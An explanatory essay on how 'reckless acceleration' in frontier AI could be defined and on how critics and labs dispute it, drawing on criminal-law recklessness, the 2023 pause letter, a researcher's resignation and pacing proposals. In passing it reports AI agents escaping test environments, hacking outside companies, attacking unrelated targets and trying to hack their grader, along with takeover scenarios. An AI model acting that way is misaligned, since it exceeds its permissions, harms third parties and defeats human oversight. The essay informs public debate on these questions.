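# What counts as reckless acceleration in frontier AI development, and how labs contest it

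## What acceleration is and what would make it reckless

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build these models are known in the field as labs, although some belong to very large businesses. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts graded nine labs: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral in France, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The argument over pace is mostly about Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

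A model's capabilities are what it can do, which is separate from how safely or reliably it does it. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks a model to make software pass its tests and the model deletes the tests, that is a failure of alignment, whether or not the model could have fixed the software.

Since 2023, people inside and outside the labs have argued over whether capabilities are growing recklessly fast. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports researchers' complaint that the leading companies are racing to build more capable systems while safety falls behind. Some critics consider any race towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) reckless, however careful the developers are. Others care less about speed than about whether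 safeguards keep up. Anthropic's leaders have long argued that careful developers should stay at the front, and some people think slowing down is the greater danger. These groups often mean different things by "acceleration" and "recklessness".

### Three things people call acceleration

To accelerate AI is to make capabilities arrive sooner than they otherwise would. A lab can work fast and still accelerate AI very little if a rival would have reached the same result a month later. Publishing one useful method, however, may accelerate every lab. Anyone who accuses a lab of accelerating AI therefore needs some view of what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

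The plainest case of acceleration is a lab advancing its own models by buying more computing power, hiring researchers, finding better training methods, or dropping steps that used to come before a release. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this from outside in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

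A lab can also make its rivals hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this effect formally. Labs compete for a commercial prize that depends on when each of them arrives, while a catastrophe at any one lab would destroy what all of them stand to gain. For a racing lab to accept one more month of delay, the delay must remove more danger than it would if every lab had to follow one common rule, because the racing lab would lose ground to its rivals and because part of the danger from its own haste falls on them. The difference between those two amounts is the "racing wedge". Adding labs to the model raises the amount that each racing lab requires.

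Acceleration can also come from using AI to speed up AI research. The process of AI systems helping to build better AI systems is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term writers use in both a strict and a loose sense. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve "full" recursive self-improvement for a possible future in which AI systems build their own successors and people mostly oversee and check. On the evidence they had in June 2026, they thought it more likely that AI would do most of the labour while people still set the direction and judged the results. Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was already starting to happen across the industry. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, puts the field in the "early-to-middle stages" of it.

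These statements conflict less than they seem to. Everyone in the last paragraph accepts that AI now does much of the work of AI research, and they differ partly over whether partial automation deserves the name. There is real disagreement about how much it matters. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see the road to fully automated research and a loss of human control, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. According to Lorica, METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration.

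These are worth distinguishing because a lab bears different blame for each. It chooses its own pace but not how its rivals respond. Rivals remain answerable for what they do, though a lab that can foresee their response can hardly ignore it. Handing research over to AI also raises the worry that people may follow less and less of the work. More than a thousand lab employees warned in a July 2026 statement, which Clark reprints in full, that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

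### Recklessness and negligence in law

Criminal law's careful definition of recklessness is a useful place to start. The American Law Institute drafted the *Model Penal Code* for US state legislatures to copy. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code aimed to replace vague old words such as "maliciously" with four fixed mental states. From most to least blameworthy, a person may act purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Some states wrote the definitions into law, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Recklessness* provision uses nearly the same words as the Code.

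Under section 2.02, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Negligence also requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk and a gross deviation, but the negligent person failed to notice a risk he should have noticed. A driver who sees a red light and goes through it is reckless, while one who missed the light because he was looking at the radio is at most negligent.

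A large risk does not by itself make conduct reckless. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code drafters' example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient, but who reasonably believes the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon knowingly runs a huge risk and is not reckless. The drafters told juries to weigh the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct, and the circumstances the person knew of. They conceded that no formula could turn those factors into a verdict, because any statement of the final judgment would beg the question, so someone has to consider the conduct as a whole and decide whether to condemn it.

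A person can know that what he is doing is risky but never think through which harms he is risking. Ferzan (2001) discusses this case in *Opaque Recklessness*. Such a person does not fit the Code's definition neatly, and Ferzan argues that the law would need a wider definition, or a new mental state, to cover him. Amodei and other heads of AI labs have written at length about the danger of losing control of AI systems, so they can hardly plead ignorance of it in general. But this does not mean they know that a particular model, on a particular date, has a particular fault. And in a company, the engineer who found the fault and the executive who approved the release may be different people.

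### Four questions for any accusation

The Code suggests four things to ask when someone calls a lab's conduct reckless:

- How large was the risk, counting both how likely the harm was and how bad it would have been?
- Did the developer know of it?
- What justified running it?
- What precautions did the developer take?

Precautions matter under the Code's definition in two ways, though it does not name them. They change how much risk remains, and a careful person in the same position would have taken some.

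This test is an aid for the reader, and the disputants did not agree to it. Few of them state any test. Amodei writes that building AI "too fast is reckless" but gives no figure for how fast that is. The advocacy groups who sued five AI companies in November 2026 brought their case under California's unfair competition law, which sets a different standard. The legal test is also hard to apply to this industry, because the Code compares a person with a law-abiding person in the same situation, and only a few companies have ever been in the situation of a frontier lab. If a lab is measured against its rivals, a practice that all of them follow will look normal however dangerous it is. Measuring it against a more cautious standard requires first arguing for that standard, and much of the dispute is about what that standard should be.

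### An invented case

Suppose a lab normally tests a new model for six weeks before release. When a rival announces a launch, the lab cuts testing to one week and releases its model.

The lab's own records would help in estimating the risk. If the full six weeks of tests found a serious fault in four of its last twenty models, and in three of those four the fault appeared only after the first week, then one week of testing would have missed serious faults in three of the twenty models, or 15 percent. Twenty is a small sample, though, and a much more capable model may fail in ways the old ones never did. Severity matters as much as likelihood, since a fault that lets criminals use the model to break into hospitals is far worse than one that makes it give poor tax advice. It also matters whether the lab runs the model on its own computers, where it can switch the model off, or lets people download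 it, after which it cannot take the model back.

If the head of testing put the 15 percent figure in a memo and the chief executive read it, the lab knew the figure. If the records sat in a database and nobody looked at them, the lab would be negligent under the Code, provided the lapse was gross enough. A chief executive who said "I know this is risky" and asked nothing further would be close to Ferzan's case.

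The lab argues that its rival would otherwise have taken its customers. The surgeon's defence was that no safer course was open, but the lab would struggle to say the same, because it could have released the model to a few hundred customers and continued testing. The surgeon's patient also stands to gain from the operation, whereas many of the people a faulty model might harm have nothing to do with the lab. However, a quick release may be the careful choice if the new model repairs a dangerous weakness in one that millions already use, because a five-week delay would then harm people too.

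The relevant precautions are watching for misuse after the release, blocking the most dangerous uses, continuing to test, and having a plan for withdrawal. A lab comes close to the Code's definition if it had the memo, passed over the limited release and took none of these precautions, but not if it was repairing a known weakness and took all of them. Most real disputes will fall somewhere between these cases, and outsiders will not have the memo.

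The same case shows that one kind of acceleration can happen without another. The public gets the model five weeks early, but the capabilities already existed inside the lab, so the lab's own research may not have sped up at all, though its rivals may well speed up in response. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company's decision to reduce safety testing puts pressure on the others to match it, and the 15 percent figure leaves out any faults that they then let through. If the lab's engineers had been using the model to build its successor since training ended, some of the risk began before the testing did, and a longer wait before release would not have reduced that risk.

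### The 2023 pause letter and what followed

The current public dispute dates from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The letter asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It described an "out-of-control race" and called for a pause that included all key developers and that outsiders could verify. If the labs would not act, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI development could continue.

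Unusually for this dispute, the letter sets a test for when developers should build powerful AI systems. They should do so only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and they need stronger grounds for that confidence the more a system could do to the world. This test is stricter than the Code because the developer has to show beforehand that the risk is manageable, whereas under the Code a prosecutor has to show that it was substantial and unjustifiable. The letter has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but the major labs did not pause. Amodei later wrote that a pause had made little sense at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

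The main events to November 2026 run as follows.

- 29 March 2023: the pause letter, which carries the date 22 March, became public. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records that Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among those who signed.
- 2025: the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely, and strong public support.
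- December 2025: OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* and said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.
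- 28 July 2026: lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a request that the US government help develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and stresses that they asked for preparation and did not call for a change of pace now.
- 9 September 2026: news broke that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was resigning with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", the phrase in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.
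- September 2026: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for a slower advance in capabilities.
- 5 November 2026: METR published its assessment of Anthropic.
- 12 November 2026: four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, with Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).
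- November 2026: Amodei published the second part of his essay, with an outline for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

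## The view that racing to superintelligence is reckless in itself

The lab in the invented case could have behaved well by testing for longer or releasing its model to fewer people. Some critics think no adjustment of that kind can excuse a race to superintelligence, because nobody yet knows enough to build one safely. Their argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence could cause human extinction, or something about as bad.
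2. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.
3. The developers know both of these things and say so.
4. No private benefit justifies imposing such a risk on people who have not agreed to it.

The premises fit the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness fairly well. The possibility of extinction and the lack of an alignment method make the risk substantial, the developers' own statements show that they are conscious of it, and the point about private benefit makes it unjustifiable. A lab's precautions matter little to this argument because people who make it believe that no adequate precaution exists yet, so they call the race itself reckless, and not just how a particular lab runs it.

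The argument does not require a high probability of extinction. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1 percent chance of killing everyone carries the same expected number of deaths as killing 80 million people for certain. At 0.1 percent, the figure is eight million. A developer who wants to rebut the argument by disputing the odds therefore has to show that the probability is very low. But the same arithmetic can make almost any invented probability look intolerable, so critics also need evidence that this risk should be taken seriously, and much of what they cite comes from people who work at the labs.

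### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reproduces most of what he wrote. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to self-improving superintelligence. He expected AI systems to soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He said the people building them sincerely believed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press had told him in private that they were afraid.

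Coxon also tried to explain why these people carried on. He thought that many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He called accepting that race a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not launch. He wrote that anyone who tried to rush through alignment ought to have extraordinary confidence that no better course was available. The Code's drafters excused a surgeon who reasonably believed there was no safer option, but Coxon wants much more than reasonable belief from a company that puts everyone at risk.

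Coxon grants that Anthropic is careful but still says it is behaving irresponsibly. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, reports that he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and was not currently cutting corners on safety. He told CNN that today's AI does not threaten civilisation. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected any company under pressure to race to start skipping steps in its oversight. He also thought that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pushing ahead. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* relays from the Wall Street Journal his general view that, without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company can responsibly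 develop AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks.

Two of his former colleagues then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

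Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. As Nolan reports, Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that nobody can yet align such systems dependably. He said researchers can at best offer "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

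A few days later, Amodei said in a CNN interview that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post comparing their statements, concludes that they agree only about what the problem is. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei's plan for pacing frontier development did not involve halting training or technical progress.

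### Why the admissions matter

Under the Code, recklessness differs from negligence because it requires awareness of the risk. Hubinger and Marks have given up any claim to be unaware of it themselves, and Amodei, who decides what Anthropic does, has come close to giving up that claim for the company. He has also been fairly specific about some of the dangers. In September he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

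If many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes, as Coxon's comparison with Anthropic suggests, they are closer to negligence, or to the half-aware risk-taker in Ferzan's case. People at Anthropic who understand the danger and continue are closer to recklessness, although Coxon considers Anthropic the more responsible company. A test based only on knowledge would therefore count candour against a lab, and a lab could appear less reckless by saying less about the danger.

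Axios notes the criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the dangers to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as the dominant companies. If that were so, the admissions would be poor evidence of what anyone at the labs believes. Coxon, at least, had little to gain at Anthropic, since he left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI. It would also be odd for a company to promote itself by having its head of alignment science announce that it has no plan for aligning its most ambitious product. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found replies like Hubinger's more shocking than the resignation.

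The admissions are narrower than the headlines suggested. Hubinger added that he thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries about a system nobody has built, a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. A lab could accept everything he said, agree that building an unaligned superintelligence would be reckless, and promise to stop before that point. This is roughly Amodei's position. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Whether the race is already reckless then depends on whether a lab could recognise when it had to stop.

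### Driving in fog near a cliff

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, thinks slowing down is not enough. In response to Amodei's September essay, he asked readers to imagine driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that they can hardly see their own hands, with no idea where the edge is. He likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50 km/h, and said the driver has to stop the car.

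Häggström thought even this was too kind once Amodei had published the second part of the essay. Anthropic would now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving the capabilities of later models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 km/h to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its own AI. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, so by his reckoning the promise gives humanity less than three extra months. He added that six generations might be a gross overestimate.

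Slowing down helps some drivers in fog. Ignoring reaction time, a car braking hard on a dry road needs about 45 metres to stop from 90 km/h and about 14 from 50, so a driver who can see 20 metres ahead would stop in time only at the lower speed. Slowing to 50 would not save a driver who can see only half a metre. Häggström's image therefore depends on an assumption about how much warning a lab would get, which is the point in dispute. Amodei wants a risk assessment for each new frontier model and outside evaluators working inside the labs. Both would improve visibility, but the labs may still see very little. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said in November that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

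The car analogy also leaves out competitors. Anthropic has argued that a pause by a single lab would change which lab leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Häggström replies on moral grounds that a lab on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. This is hard to dispute if stopping would delay the disaster. But if a rival would cause the disaster just as soon, the lab that stopped would not be responsible for it, yet everyone would be in the same danger. The argument therefore depends heavily on how rivals respond.

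### Bans, pauses and an international deal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the most complete halt. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it or how carefully. They reason that developers train modern AI systems without designing their inner workings, so they cannot choose what goals a system ends up with, and that a superintelligence with almost any other goals would have no reason to keep people alive. They call for an international ban, under which governments would gather advanced chips in places that inspectors can monitor, outlaw research into more efficient training, and be prepared to use force against a data centre that broke the rules.

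The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, would also stop now but has a plan in case other countries refuse to. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. Under this plan, the US should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers should resume only if those talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless. They should then proceed as slowly as they can without losing to China, while the US also looks for ways to slow China down.

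Lifland and his colleagues think a deal is needed because making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. A slowdown only inside the US would use up the lead before researchers had finished the work. They read Amodei as believing that domestic measures could be enough. They are less critical than Häggström of the 14-day wait, which they call "non-negligible" and useful as practice.

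The AI Futures Project would accept a slow race as the least bad choice if a hostile government insisted on a fast one, so it does not hold that building superintelligence under present conditions is always wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept even a slow race, because they think it makes no difference who wins.

Christiano proposed a more limited pause in November 2026. He runs the Alignment Research Center, formerly led alignment at OpenAI, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers move at full speed.

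Christiano's estimates of a more than 10 percent risk of AI takeover and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence roughly imply a more than 30 percent chance that people would lose control if superintelligence arrived that soon. This assumes that only a superintelligent AI could take over. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as putting the chance of disaster at 50 percent if developers proceed as fast as they can.

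Christiano argues that labs should immediately stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. If a lab builds something very powerful, sees signs of trouble and wants to hold it back, weak security would let an adversary steal the model or the methods behind it and carry on, which would make it very hard for the lab to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the algorithmic work. He thought repairing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people share his view, but thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on it.

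Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said in early September that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a system of regulation.

### How well the premises hold up

None of these probabilities comes from an agreed method. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger gave a personal estimate of something without precedent, and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at effectively zero. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts poll of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about people losing control of AI and this causing such an outcome, the typical answer rose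 to 10 percent. This is inconsistent, because an outcome with one particular cause cannot be likelier than the same outcome from any cause. The survey answers are therefore little more than a rough measure of how worried researchers are.

The usual reply is that the decision does not depend on the exact probability. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that a burst of rapid self-improvement will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20 percent. They also disagreed about how well very capable AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that present models mostly seem nice. But they agreed that either probability is high enough that the world needs a sensible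 plan. This reply works against someone who puts the probability at 2 percent, but not against someone who has reasons for putting it at zero. The labs' admissions do not settle that dispute, because they are evidence of what developers believe about the risk, not of its actual size.

The claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence has better support, since people who work on the problem say the same. Those who want to continue mostly answer that someone will find a way in time. According to Nolan, both companies hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. He reports that their executives say stronger models already seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says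 he has seen no plan that would make things likely to go well if superintelligence arrived in 2027.

The premise about private benefit is true but too narrow to support the conclusion. Amodei defends Anthropic's work by saying that AI will bring great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first, not by pointing to the company's profits. Coxon himself remains enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine. To condemn the race, the critics have to show either that these public benefits are not worth the risk, or that a company has no right to make that choice for everyone else. Coxon relies mainly on the second argument, which would hold even if the risk were worth taking.

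Other critics complained that Coxon offered nothing to act on. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that he named no project to shut down, suggested no legislation and shared no documents. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who observed that he had revealed no non-public information about either company. The demand for documents partly misses his point. Coxon objected to two companies racing to build something they think might kill everyone. This was already public, and he was not alleging hidden misconduct. But outsiders cannot check what executives told him in private.

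He raised the possibility of a temporary ban and told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, with international agreements to follow. The proposal is still thin, since he did not say how long a ban should last, who would enforce it or what would end it.

Amodei raised a related difficulty with the 2023 proposals when he asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The question has better answers now. Christiano would spend six to twelve months on security, which does not require a stronger model. The AI Futures Project would use a pause to negotiate. Researchers also have more to study, because models from several developers have since broken out of test environments and into real companies without anyone asking them to. Amodei himself now wants slower progress, so he presumably sees some use for the time.

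The benefits of a pause of many years are harder to predict. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that making future AI safer will require more powerful AI, although he also thinks that racing towards recursive self-improvement is risky and favours a slowdown. If he is right, a complete halt would delay some of the safety research that is meant to allow development to resume. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept that delay. Governments might find it much easier to agree to a year of security work than to a ban that lasts until someone solves alignment, because nobody can say when that will be.

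## The view that careful developers should stay at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders accept much of what these critics say about the danger, yet they conclude that a careful company should be building some of the most capable models in the world. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many companies and states could build powerful AI, so it will arrive even if the most careful developers stay out.
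2. How dangerous it is will depend on how its developers build it.
3. A careful company that succeeds commercially can lead others to adopt its safety practices, and it has more influence the closer it is to the front.
4. The world is therefore safer with that company at the frontier than without it.

Amodei calls this spread of good practice through competition a "race to the top".

In his November essay, Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on developers' choices, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Developers' safeguards, and how they test them, determine whether criminals can use a model to make a biological weapon. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks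 the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero, and that well-made AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with him most sharply here, since they think no amount of care is enough with present methods.

Amodei says good practice spreads in several ways. Other labs can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. His most specific example is hiring. When a recruit has chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he names neither the practices nor the companies.

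Anthropic's chief executive denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But Coxon said his colleagues at Anthropic believed something close to that, so some of the company's staff may not share the chief executive's version of the argument.

### Where Amodei puts the limit

In September Amodei described Anthropic's strategy as a middle way between two mistakes. He said that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he has a personal reason to worry about delay, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

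He considers development too fast when capabilities improve faster than developers can make their models safe. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. A lab could double its speed without being reckless by this standard if its safety work kept up, while a slow lab that neglected safety could still be reckless. The standard is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure whether safety work is keeping up. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests that safety work is not keeping up for the most ambitious systems.

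His promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely is weaker than it may sound. The promise would not oblige Anthropic to stop if it had serious doubts about its next model but still believed that someone could, in principle, build AI safely. The promise also doesn't specify what evidence would change the company's mind.

### From rejecting a pause to proposing a slowdown

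Amodei rejected the 2023 proposals for a pause because models were so weak then. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips, and collecting data on AI's effects on jobs. He said these measures were not enough but had felt like all that was possible, because most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary technology.

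By September he had two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and wrote that developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

Amodei's second reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By his account, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the system grading them, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The damage was small, but he worried about what more capable agents could do if they were equally misaligned. Less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he wanted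 every lab to act as though the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

His change of position is fairly consistent with his old objection to a pause, that nobody would know what to do with the time. He now thinks current models can teach researchers a lot about how alignment goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

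His September plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because the law makes some kinds of coordination between competitors difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

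Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators, the one step it could take alone. The time for alignment work was to come mostly from coordination, which Amodei said would let developers slow down without losing commercial advantage or America's lead. This reliance on coordination follows from the race to the top, because a lab that slowed down alone would lose some of the influence that justifies its place at the frontier.

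In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race. The company had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every lab slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead.

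Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, moved towards binding rules. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that it came out shortly before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress. Amodei proposed that a federal law should contain at least five elements:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
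- evaluators embedded in the labs
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier more generally

He wanted the federal law to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

Anthropic also took some voluntary steps, including the 14-day wait that Häggström ridiculed. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Even if they don't overlap, the wait and the delay total about eight weeks. The rest of Amodei's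 year or two would have to come from laws and agreements that do not yet exist.

### OpenAI's case for releasing models in steps

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sets out the company's own reasons for staying at the frontier. It was published in February 2023, a month before the pause letter, and defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

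Altman argued that society would cope better with a gradual transition than a sudden one. If a company releases increasingly powerful models, people can see what the technology does, governments can write rules for it, and the economy can adjust while the stakes are fairly low. The company also learns from its mistakes while they are small. He wanted to avoid situations where developers had only "one shot to get it right". He added that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

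Altman also worried about a sudden jump in capabilities later on. In the Alignment Forum's repost, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he says that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. One reason was "compute overhang", computing power that exists but that nobody has yet used to train a more powerful model. Suppose the computing power a lab can afford for one training run triples every year. A lab that trains a new model each year uses three times as much each time. If it stops for three years and then uses everything it can afford, the next model gets 27 times as much as the last one, and the lab may have to deal with several generations of new capabilities at once.

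This is a reason to be wary of some pauses, but not all of them. The overhang builds up only if chips keep improving and accumulating while training is on hold, and the international ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would control the chips too. A lab could also resume training in small steps. The argument for gradual release supports small steps but doesn't determine how far apart they should be. Society would have much less time to adapt if a company released modest improvements every month rather than every year.

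Altman wrote that an early arrival of AGI might make coordination easier. A commenter on the Alignment Forum thought that releasing ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race and made coordination worse. They also suspected that the profit motive had shaped the reasoning.

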